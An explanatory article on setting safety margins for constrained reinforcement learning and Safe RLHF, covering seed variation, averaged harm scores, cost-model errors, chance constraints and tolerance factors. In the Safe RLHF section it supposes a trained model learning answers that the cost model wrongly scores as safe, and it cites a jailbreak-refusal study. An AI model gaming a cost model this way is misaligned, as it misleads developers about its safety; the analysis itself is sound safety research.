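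Other papers count violations but average the counts over seeds. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the average percentage of safe policies over five seeds. *CSPO* (2026) gives the average share of training epochs (rounds of collecting experience and updating the model) in which the cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. An average of 20% could mean that every run exceeded the limit in a fifth of those epochs, or that one run in five exceeded it in all of them. In the first case, nearly any run could yield a safe model if training stopped at the right moment, while in the second the developer has to identify and discard the bad runs.

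### Results for individual runs

Few papers yet report compliance run by run. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) do so in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They trained a simulated race car on a walled track with 200 barriers, under a cost limit of 25. Their method adds a reward based on how well images of the car match descriptions of safe driving. They trained the same configuration twice, using the same five seeds each time. The table shows each run's average cost at the end of training and over the last ten epochs.

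| Seed | First set: end | First set: last ten | Second set: end | Second set: last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 36.4 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 13.3 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Average | 22.4 | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Compliant runs | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All four averages are under the limit, but three of the four columns include at least one run above it. At the end of training, the second set had a lower average than the first but fewer compliant runs. Whether a run complied also depended on the period measured. In the first set, the run with seed 123 exceeded the limit at the end of training but not when measured over the last ten epochs, while the reverse was true for the run with seed 456.

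Using the same seed did not produce the same model, either. The run with seed 789 ended under the limit in the first set and over it in the second. Such differences often arise because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and training magnifies the tiny rounding errors. A developer therefore cannot assume that a seed that once produced a compliant model will do so again.

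On 20 test episodes each, the five final models from the first set had an average cost of 24.94, just under the limit, but three were over it, at 26.25, 26.95 and 53.30. When Tetteh and Fleming extended the test to 50 episodes, the average fell to 22.06 and only two models were over. On a separate 50 episodes, the average was 15.71, with one model over. The model that averaged 53.30 in the first test averaged 13.82 in the last.

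The results vary this much because a few very bad episodes dominate the averages. In the test with 20 episodes per model, 82% of episodes were within the limit, but 8% had a cost above 100. With so few test episodes, a developer can easily mistake a noncompliant model for a compliant one, or the reverse. Some of the differences between runs are therefore measurement error, and the true number of compliant models is uncertain.

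PID control had a similar problem on this track. Its three models had an average cost of 23.16 over 50 episodes, but only one model was under 25. None of the policies tested on the track finished any of its seven stages, so a low cost may just mean the car hardly moved. These results are better evidence of how much runs vary than of which method drives most safely.

Tetteh and Fleming also trained a variant of their method to different limits. Three runs trained to a limit of 25 ended with an average cost of 40.7, and one run trained to 15 ended at 33.8. The tighter limit seems to have lowered the cost, but a margin of 10 was not nearly enough to bring it under 25. This is only weak evidence about how large a margin the method needs, because there was a single run at the tighter limit and some other settings differed.

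### What a few runs can establish

Even if every run in an experiment complies, the method may still fail often. Suppose the true share of noncompliant runs is q. The chance that n independent runs all comply is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 45%, five runs would all comply about 5% of the time. Five compliant runs are therefore just about compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. The highest failure share that n compliant runs cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

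q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all compliant | Highest share of noncompliant runs not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3 divided by n is a good approximation.

All 30 of Canary's runs on EcoAnt complied, so at 95% confidence its true failure rate there is below about 10%. On IcyLake, 4 of its 30 runs failed (13%), and the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of 28%. In two columns of the race-car table, one of five runs failed, which gives an upper bound of 66%.

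A mathematical proof of safety does not depend on the number of runs. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, restrict a robot to actions that leave it a safe way back to a region known to be safe. Their proof holds if the robot starts in a state with such a way back and the equations describing its motion are correct.

Small experiments are also likely to miss occasional failures. If 13% of runs fail, as with Canary on IcyLake, an experiment with three seeds has a 65% chance of producing no failures, and one with five seeds has a 49% chance. If two teams each tested the same method with five seeds, one might report perfect compliance and the other a serious failure.

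Thirty seeds per method are enough to detect large differences in reliability. On IcyLake, 26 of Canary's 30 runs complied, compared with 16 of CVaR-CPO's 30. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. With five seeds each, similar rates would give about four compliant runs and three, a difference too small to distinguish the methods.

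These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the developer knows which of them truly comply, and that the developer chose the settings before training them. If the developer adjusts the settings until five runs all comply, those five runs will tend to overstate how often the settings produce compliant runs, for the same reason that the safest-looking checkpoint tends to be less safe than it looks. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer would need to stop adjusting the settings and then train new runs.

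Training 59 runs is practical for some simulated robots. In CRAX, PPO completed 500 million steps on a robot-arm task in 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so 59 such runs would take less than 13 hours. For a model that takes weeks to train, a developer may have only one or two runs, which is too few to show much about how often runs break the limit. If both of two runs comply, that is still compatible with a failure share of 78%.

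## In language-model training, what does an average harm score hide?

A language model can meet a limit on its average harm score and still give unsafe answers to a large share of prompts, because very safe answers to other prompts bring the average down. In the robot experiments, averaging over runs hid the runs that broke the limit. Here the average is over answers within a single run, so a developer can miss the unsafe answers even when every run meets the limit.

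### How Safe RLHF limits harm

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may be helpful to the person asking and harmful to others, and a single score combines helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured harm separately and put a limit on it.

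Their annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime. The annotators then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives each answer a single number, C.

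The safety labels give that number a fixed zero. The cost model's estimate of the chance that an answer is unsafe is

1 / (1 + exp(−C))

so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance, a cost of 5 means 99.3%, and a cost of −10 means about 0.005%. Unlike the robots' costs, these can be negative.

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

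average of C + d ≤ 0

The constraint therefore includes an offset, d, meant to control how likely harmful answers are. Training had three rounds, with d = 0 in the first and d = 3 in the other two. If the required limit is an average harm score of 0, the training limit in the later rounds was −3, a margin of 3.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, with a slightly different update from the one used for robots:

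ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average of C + d)

Suppose λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04, as in the later rounds, and the average cost is −1. With d = 0, λ falls to 0.96 and training shifts toward helpfulness, whereas with d = 3, λ rises to 1.08. Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, λ can shrink but never reaches zero, so training still puts a little weight on reducing cost even when the model is well within the limit.

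Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. The experiment doesn't show how much the margin contributed to the drop, because Dai and colleagues also retrained the reward and cost models between rounds and added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

### Safe answers can offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the weakness of this constraint "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0, although its second answer is almost certainly unsafe.

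A stricter limit may not help. With a training limit of −3, this model would no longer comply, but training could meet the limit by lowering the first answer's harm score from −10 to −11 and leaving the second at +5. A limit on the average counts a one-point reduction the same whether it comes from a safe answer or an unsafe one. If it is easier for a model to make its refusals more emphatic than to learn to refuse new kinds of request, the average may fall while the unsafe answers stay the same.

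Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each answer's cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so it penalizes only the part of the cost above zero. In the example, the two values become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and improving the first answer cannot reduce that average. Ray and colleagues' summary scores for Safety Gym treat runs in the same way.

At each training step, RePO sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It tries only to increase the reward for the safe answers, but for the unsafe ones it weighs the reward against λ times the cost, C. It then raises λ in proportion to the average of max(C, 0). Because that average is never negative, λ never falls, so the developer sets a maximum for it.

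The table shows the results for two starting models. SACPO, a third method, trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other, without reinforcement learning. The last column is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Answers with C ≤ 0 (%) | Safe answers by GPT-4's judgment (%) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
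| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72 | 59.50 | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73 | 24.95 | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |

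Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average cost to −6.92, well below the limit of 0, but the cost model still scored 23% of its answers over the limit, and GPT-4 judged 54% to be unsafe. With RePO, those shares fell to 9% and 31%. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the cost model's errors. The gap was already about 20 percentage points before any safety training.

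In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it with a limit on the average did not make it safer, but training it with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the average cost would have to be far below Safe RLHF's training limit to make unsafe answers rare. If the costs of a model's answers follow a normal distribution, both Safe RLHF results in the table imply a standard deviation of about 9.5. At an average of −3, the training limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds, 38% of answers would then have a cost above 0. Reducing that share to 5% would require an average of −15.6, and reducing it to 1% would require about −22. The calculation is rough because the costs tend to form two clusters, one safe and one unsafe. If training moves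 only the safe cluster, even an average of −22 may leave many unsafe answers.

The same calculation suggests that RePO's advantage has two sources. On Llama3.2-3B, an average of −12.43 with a standard deviation of 9.5 would put 9.5% of answers over the limit, and the measured share was 8.5%. Most of the improvement could have come from the lower average, and Safe RLHF with a tighter limit might have achieved a similar improvement. On Alpaca-7B, an average of −13.85 would put 7.2% of answers over the limit, but only 3.9% were, so RePO seems to have reduced unsafe answers by more than its average explains.

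RePO has the same limitation as the Safety Gym scores, because many small excesses can add up to the same penalty as a few large ones. A developer required to keep the probability of a violation below a set level would still have to count the answers over the limit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep the limit on the average in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their penalty is also zero below the limit, but it applies to the average cost instead of to each answer, so it is zero for the model with costs of −10 and +5. They argue that enforcing the limit on every answer would mean optimizing for the worst case over all possible answers, which would make training brittle. This objection is weaker against RePO, which averages the excesses, so a single extreme answer doesn't determine the whole penalty.

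### A margin does not correct the cost model

If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −10, that answer meets any limit a developer is likely to set. It also lowers the average, so training that limits the average doesn't discourage it. RePO doesn't discourage it either, because it treats the answer as safe and rewards the model for making it more helpful.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe in agreement with the human labels 95.6% of the time. In the later rounds, which included the harder prompts, accuracy was about 85%. The labels are uncertain too, since the crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time.

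Training against a cost model can also make a method look better than it is. In the table above, the cost model scores 91% of Safe RLHF's answers on Alpaca-7B as within the limit, compared with 81% of SACPO's. By GPT-4's judgment, SACPO does better, at 60% compared with 51%. The reversal may be due to the difference in prompts, but it would also occur if the model trained with Safe RLHF had learned to produce answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

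Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to certain words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this is not realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model rated that answer unsafe. It also rated unsafe a refusal that called the requested act "dangerous and unethical". Such errors push a model away from harmless answers, and a tighter limit adds to that pressure.

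Pandit and colleagues also argue that the rankings can overwhelm the safety labels. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings could push a safe answer's score above zero just because the other four answers are safer. This argument counts each label only once. In Dai and colleagues' loss function, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so each label is counted four times. If all five answers are safe and the model can set each score freely, the labels then keep all five scores below zero. The keyword errors don't depend on this argument, because Pandit and colleagues observed them in actual scores.

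A margin can cover errors in the cost model if the developer knows how large they can be. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) bounds the error in a learned score and tightens the limit by that amount. Suppose the true average cost must be at most 0, and the learned cost of any answer is off by at most 2. A model whose average learned cost is −2 or lower must then have a true average of 0 or lower. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of human comparisons, so halving the margin takes about four times as many comparisons.

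Latham and Moharrami's bound assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, so it does not automatically apply to a large neural network like the Safe RLHF cost model, which learns its own features. They also state that their guarantee covers the average over a fixed set of prompts, not each prompt or answer. Their experiment on language-model answers used a version of the method without the tightened limit, so it doesn't show how large the margin would be in practice.

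### How researchers choose the limit

In recent experiments, the limit often depends on what the starting model can achieve. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set the limit on average cost at −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and at 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. They chose these limits because the Llama model already had a low average cost, whereas the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. They used the same limits when they trained the models with Safe RLHF for comparison.

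This is a sensible way to design an experiment, because a limit that the model already meets would test nothing. But it doesn't determine what limit a developer should require at deployment. People who use the two models face the same harms, so starting out less safe doesn't justify a looser limit. Without a required limit that is independent of the model, a developer can't judge whether −4 is strict or lenient, or calculate a margin.

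The numbers may not share a scale. Latham and Moharrami point out that comparisons between answers determine only the differences in their scores. Adding 5 to every answer's score leaves all the comparisons unchanged but turns an average of −4 into an average of 1. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using safety labels to set the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model on comparisons of harmfulness, so its zero need not separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

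They also tested a range of limits for Llama-3.2-3B, using a method that leaves the model unchanged. The model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and the method picks the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
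| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | – | Not achievable |

If the required limit were −2, a margin of 1 would change nothing, because picking the most helpful answers already gives an average harm score of −3.50. A margin of 2.5 would need a λ of 17, and the harm score would then dominate the choice of answers. A margin of 3 would be impossible to meet by selection. Training may reach lower harm scores than selection can, because it can change the answers a model gives.

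When Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the selected answers, its harmlessness ratings barely changed as λ increased. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models). Another possible explanation is that the reductions in cost made little real difference to safety.

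### Keeping a margin throughout training

A model can also break the limit during training and comply at the end. This matters if people see the answers of unfinished models, or if the developer may stop training at any point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a logarithmic barrier to keep the average within the limit at every step. If m is the current distance between the average and the limit, training maximizes

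average reward + η × log(m)

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as m approaches zero. A small loss of margin costs η/m per unit, so the pressure to stay away from the limit is ten times as strong at m = 0.01 as at m = 0.1. As with IP3O's early penalty, training settles where reward and penalty balance, which is at m = η/λ if a unit of margin costs λ in reward. With η = 0.1 and λ = 2, for example, the model would stop 0.05 inside the limit.

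The barrier works only if training never jumps across the limit and the estimate of m is reliable. The method subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin and restricts each update to using at most half of what remains. It also has to start from a model that already complies. Under further assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that every model used during training stays within the limit with high probability. This guarantee requires a great many human judgments, and the number grows roughly with the eighth power of the desired precision, so doubling the precision takes about 256 times as many.

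They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training only eight adjustable parameters and simulating the human judgments with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. Over three seeds, the barrier method's smallest estimated margin was +0.025. A method that uses a multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, was over the limit at 43.5% of training steps, and its worst estimated margin was −0.51. However, it ended with a helpfulness score of 2.94, compared with 2.74 for the barrier method and 2.39 at the start. Its average over only the steps within the limit was still 2.86.

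The barrier limits average harm, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. Another approach, high-confidence RLHF, replaces this limit with a probabilistic guarantee about the finished model.

### Differences between runs

Run-to-run variation is a separate problem from unsafe answers within one model, and the results above give little idea of its size. Peng and colleagues report a single value for each method. All three seeds in the barrier experiment complied, but if the proof's assumptions do not hold, three seeds are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 63%.

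There is little evidence from repeated safety training of language models, and the closest studies did not use a safety limit. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per set and two safety-training seeds per run. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

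Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests written to get around its safeguards. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed, which sets the order of the examples, 19%. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%. In terms of standard deviation, the square root of variance, changing only the seed produced a spread about 44% as large as the spread across all 150 models. A developer who also repeats pretraining on the same data should expect a spread about 71% as large. These figures are relative, and a developer would need the spread in percentage points to set a margin.

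The models learned from example answers and preferences, without a multiplier. A multiplier might reduce the spread by correcting runs that drift from the limit, or increase it by making the harm score swing up and down.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give absolute figures in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, but for training that makes models less safe. They trained two existing models further on ordinary instructions with no safety content, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds. Randomness in the answers contributed to this range, but by itself it would give five identical models an average range of at most about 5 points, so the seeds probably made a real difference in that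 case.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request and then comply when asked again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying across repeated samples for 7.8% of prompts at a temperature of 0 and for 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Because this variation occurs within a single finished model, a developer who tests two models only once per prompt could mistake it for a difference between training runs.

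A developer may need to allow for variation both between a model's answers and between training runs. Suppose at most 5% of a model's answers may have a harm score above 0, and the scores within each model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9.5, as in the calculation for Safe RLHF. The model's average score must then be −15.6 or lower. If the averages of different runs also vary, with a standard deviation of 2, training to −15.6 would leave half of the runs with too many unsafe answers. For 95% of runs to comply, the training limit would have to be about −18.9. Of that margin, 15.6 covers the variation between answers and 3.3 covers the variation between runs. The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption, and a developer would have to repeat the training several times to measure the actual value.

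## How is a permitted failure rate turned into a margin?

A developer can turn a permitted failure rate into a margin by multiplying the standard deviation of the cost by a number that depends on the rate. For a rate of 2%, that number is about 2 if costs are normally distributed and 7 if the shape of their distribution is unknown. The result is a first estimate, because a model retrained to a tighter limit may not change by the amount intended. Engineers who use backoffs therefore retrain and measure until the failure rate is low enough.

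### From a probability to a multiple of the standard deviation

Chance constraints go back to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who introduced them in operations research in 1959. Suppose that at most 2% of a model's episodes may cost more than 25, so that the cost threshold, ℓ, is 25 and the permitted violation probability, ε, is 0.02. Let μ be the model's average cost and σ the standard deviation between its episodes. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the requirement is the same as

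μ + z × σ ≤ ℓ

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For 2%, z is 2.05. The limit on a probability has become a limit on the average, with a margin of z × σ. If σ is 5, the margin is 10.3 and the average cost must be 14.7 or less.

Cantelli's inequality gives a margin without assuming a normal distribution. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any positive m,

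P(cost ≥ μ + m) ≤ σ² / (σ² + m²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for m gives a margin of

m = σ × √(1/ε − 1)

For a 2% failure rate, the square root is √49, or 7. If σ is 5, the margin is 35, which is more than the limit of 25. Since costs cannot be negative, no model with that spread can satisfy the constraint. Training would have to reduce the variation in cost between episodes as well as the average. A model with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 would just comply, since 11 + 7 × 2 = 25.

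Some distributions need a multiple of 7. In the earlier example, where 98% of episodes have a cost of 10 and 2% have a cost of 200, the higher cost is exactly seven standard deviations above the mean. A rule based only on the mean and standard deviation cannot distinguish this case from a harmless one, so it can't safely use a smaller multiple.

### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, offers a choice between these two multiples. At a rate of 2%, the worst 2% of episodes may cost at most 25 on average. Any model that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint. If more than 2% of its episodes cost over 25, all of the worst 2% would too, and their average cost would be above the limit.

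A model can satisfy the chance constraint without satisfying the CVaR constraint. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, ten have a cost of 60, ten have a cost of 20 and the rest have lower costs. Only 1% of episodes exceed the limit of 25, so the model satisfies the chance constraint, but the worst 2% have an average cost of 40. CVaR depends on how large the violations are, whereas the chance constraint depends only on how many there are.

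Training algorithms usually calculate CVaR with the formula

CVaR = minimum over η of: η + (average of max(cost − η, 0)) / ε

The best η is the cost that separates the worst 2% of episodes from the rest, which is 20 in the example. The ten worst episodes each exceed 20 by 40, so the excess averages 0.4 over all 1,000 episodes, and 20 + 0.4/0.02 is again 40.

The number of standard deviations that CVaR requires as a margin depends on the actual distribution. For a normal distribution and a rate of 2%, it is 2.42, slightly more than the 2.05 for the chance constraint. For the distribution with costs of 10 and 200, it is 7. As Tangri and Calliess explain, the bound from Cantelli's inequality equals the largest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance could have. A model that satisfies the Cantelli constraint therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint.

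| Permitted failure rate | Chance constraint, normal costs | CVaR, normal costs | Cantelli, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 2% | 2.05 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 31.6 |

The assumed shape of the distribution matters more as the permitted failure rate falls. Going from 2% to 0.1% multiplies the normal margin by about 1.5 and the Cantelli margin by 4.5.

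Like a violation probability, CVaR becomes harder to estimate as the permitted rate ε falls, because the estimate depends on fewer episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that the estimate's relative variance is proportional to 1/(εN) for a batch of N episodes. For the Cantelli constraint, it is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost, so lowering ε does not make the estimate noisier. This advantage disappears when costs are rare. If only one episode in 50 has any cost, f is 2%, the same as ε at a permitted rate of 2%.

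A constraint also gives no protection if training fails to satisfy it. In the 30-seed comparison described earlier, CVaR-CPO averaged a violation rate of 3.8% on EcoAnt, although any model that satisfied its constraint would have had a rate of 2% or less.

### How far off a normal tail can be

The same experiments show that a normal distribution can badly underestimate the rate of rare violations. Once Canary, the method based on Cantelli's inequality, had settled, the cost limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the average cost on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. A normal distribution would then predict violation rates of about one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, which Tangri and Calliess calculate to be about 2 million and 30,000 times the predicted rates.

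Cantelli's inequality errs by much less, and in the safe direction, because it overestimates the violation rate. At 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, its upper bounds are 2.6% and 3.8%, about 13 and 3.5 times the actual rates.

Assuming that costs are normally distributed causes a much smaller error when the permitted failure rate is 2% than when it is very low. Suppose costs actually follow an exponential distribution, in which most episodes cost little and a few cost a lot. A margin of 2.05 standard deviations, meant to leave 2% of episodes over the limit, then leaves 4.7%. A margin of 6.1 standard deviations leaves 0.08% over the limit, about 1.5 million times the rate under a normal distribution. A normal distribution may therefore be a tolerable approximation when a developer permits a few percent of failures, but it is useless for setting a margin when the permitted rate is one in a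 million.

The Cantelli margin can be larger than necessary. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of Canary's 60 runs reached the full margin of seven standard deviations, yet 56 kept their violation rate at 2% or less. In a test on IcyLake, Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted rate and found that the actual rate settled at a quarter to a half of it. A developer who saw this in pilot runs could give the algorithm a higher permitted rate than the one required and check that the models still meet the required one.

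### Variation between runs

The same formula gives a margin for runs, but it uses the standard deviation of average cost across finished models. If that standard deviation is 3 and 95% of runs must have an average of 25 or less, the margin is 1.64 × 3, or 4.9, and the training limit is 20.1. The variation between one model's episodes does not affect this margin, because the requirement concerns each model's average.

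When the requirement applies to individual episodes, the developer needs both margins, as in the earlier calculation for harm scores. In the example with a standard deviation of 5 between episodes, a compliant model's average can be at most 14.7. For 95% of runs to comply, their averages must center on 14.7 − 4.9, or 9.8.

Combining the two variances instead gives 5² + 3² = 34 for the episodes of all the runs together, which is a standard deviation of 5.8. A margin of 2.05 times that is 12.0, so the developer would train to 13.0. Safe runs would again make up for unsafe ones, so exactly 2% of all episodes would exceed 25 even though 28% of the runs would produce a model with more than 2% of its episodes over the limit.

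The two variances are also easy to mix up when measuring them. A developer observes each model's average over a limited number of test episodes, so the measured averages vary more than the true ones:

measured variance between runs = true variance between runs + (variance between episodes) / (episodes per model)

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 between episodes and 3 between the models' true averages. If each model gets 20 test episodes, the measured averages will have a standard deviation of √(9 + 400/20), or about 5.4. Using 5.4 instead of 3 would raise the margin from 4.9 to 8.9. The developer can subtract the variance due to measurement error or run more test episodes. More episodes can't bring the spread below 3, because that part comes from training.

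The opposite mistake, underestimating the spread between runs, is more dangerous. Many papers report the standard error of the average, which is smaller than that spread. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 1.3. A developer who mistook it for the spread between runs would set a margin of 2.2 instead of 4.9, and 23% of runs would exceed the limit instead of 5%.

### When a few seeds must give the spread

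So far we have assumed that the developer knows the standard deviation between runs. In practice they have to estimate it from a few pilot runs, and the estimate may be much too low. With five runs, there is a 5% chance that the measured standard deviation is less than 42% of the true one, so a true value of 3 could be measured as 1.3 or less.

A one-sided tolerance factor makes the margin large enough to allow for this. It is a number k chosen so that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs will have a cost below

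average of the pilot runs + k × their standard deviation

For normally distributed costs, k is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution, divided by √n, where n is the number of pilot runs. The distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality parameter of 1.645 × √n. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists k as 7.655 for three runs, 4.202 for five and 2.911 for ten. For 30 runs, k is 2.22.

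A developer who will deploy only one more run may not need such a strict guarantee. A prediction bound is a limit that the next run has a 95% chance of falling below, accounting for random variation in both the pilot runs and the new run. Its factor is the 95th percentile of an ordinary t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by √(1 + 1/n).

The table gives both factors and the training limits they imply when the required limit is 25, the measured standard deviation is 3, and costs center on the training limit.

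| Pilot runs | Tolerance factor (95% of runs, 95% confidence) | Training limit | Prediction factor (next run, 95%) | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 2.0 | 3.37 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 12.4 | 2.34 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 16.3 | 1.92 | 19.2 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 18.3 | 1.73 | 19.8 |
| Spread known exactly | 1.64 | 20.1 | 1.64 | 20.1 |

With three pilot runs, the tolerance factor uses up nearly the entire limit. Going from three runs to ten raises the training limit by 14, while going from ten to 30 raises it by only 2. If a tight limit greatly reduces reward, a few extra pilot runs may therefore be worthwhile.

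A developer who will train many models with the same settings, or who must convince a regulator that the settings are reliable, needs the tolerance factor. For a single release, the prediction factor is more directly relevant, although it allows for an unlucky pilot only on average. Accepting 75% confidence instead of 95% also reduces the margin, because the handbook's factor for five observations falls from 4.202 to 2.463. The training limit would then be 17.6.

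If the pilot runs' average cost differs from their training limit, the developer should start from the measured average. Suppose five runs are trained to a limit of 20, but their costs average 21 with a standard deviation of 3. The tolerance bound is 21 + 4.2 × 3 = 33.6, so the average would have to fall by 8.6 to bring the bound down to 25.

Both factors assume that run averages are normally distributed, and a few disastrous runs, like Canary's on IcyLake, would violate that assumption. A method that works for any distribution is to train 59 runs and take the highest cost among them. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs will have a cost no higher than that, for the same reason that 59 compliant runs rule out a failure rate above 5%.

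### A stricter rate for a limited sample

A margin on the failure rate can also protect against having too few test episodes. Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, minimize an objective subject to a random constraint that must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The exact probability is usually too hard to calculate, so they replace it with the share of N random samples in which the constraint holds. The sampled problem permits a failure rate of α, which may differ from the required rate, ε.

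With α equal to ε, the chosen decision may well break the true constraint. The search favors decisions that were lucky in the sample, just as picking the safest-looking checkpoint favors lucky measurements. With α smaller than ε, this becomes unlikely as the sample grows. If K of the possible decisions truly violate the constraint, the chance that any of them passes is at most

K × exp(−2N(ε − α)²)

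Suppose a developer has 1,000 finished policies, requires a true violation rate of at most 2%, and wants 95% confidence that every policy that passes complies. If the developer accepts only policies with a sample violation rate of at most 1%, the formula gives about 49,500 episodes. Accepting rates up to 1.5% requires four times as many, because the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the accepted rate and the 2% limit.

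This formula overestimates the number of episodes needed when violations are rare. The tighter Chernoff bound reduces the number from 49,500 to about 3,200. A test that allows no violations needs only 491 episodes, but most good policies would fail it. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the permitted rate, would have only a 9% chance of passing.

Setting α above ε instead gives a looser problem whose best solution is probably at least as good as the best decision that truly complies. Luedtke and Ahmed use that solution to check how much a cautious one loses. In the example, the developer could find the highest reward among all policies with violations in at most 3% of the sampled episodes. With about 15,000 episodes, there is a 95% chance that no compliant policy on the list earns more. If the policy selected at 1% earns nearly as much, the stricter rate has reduced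 the reward only slightly.

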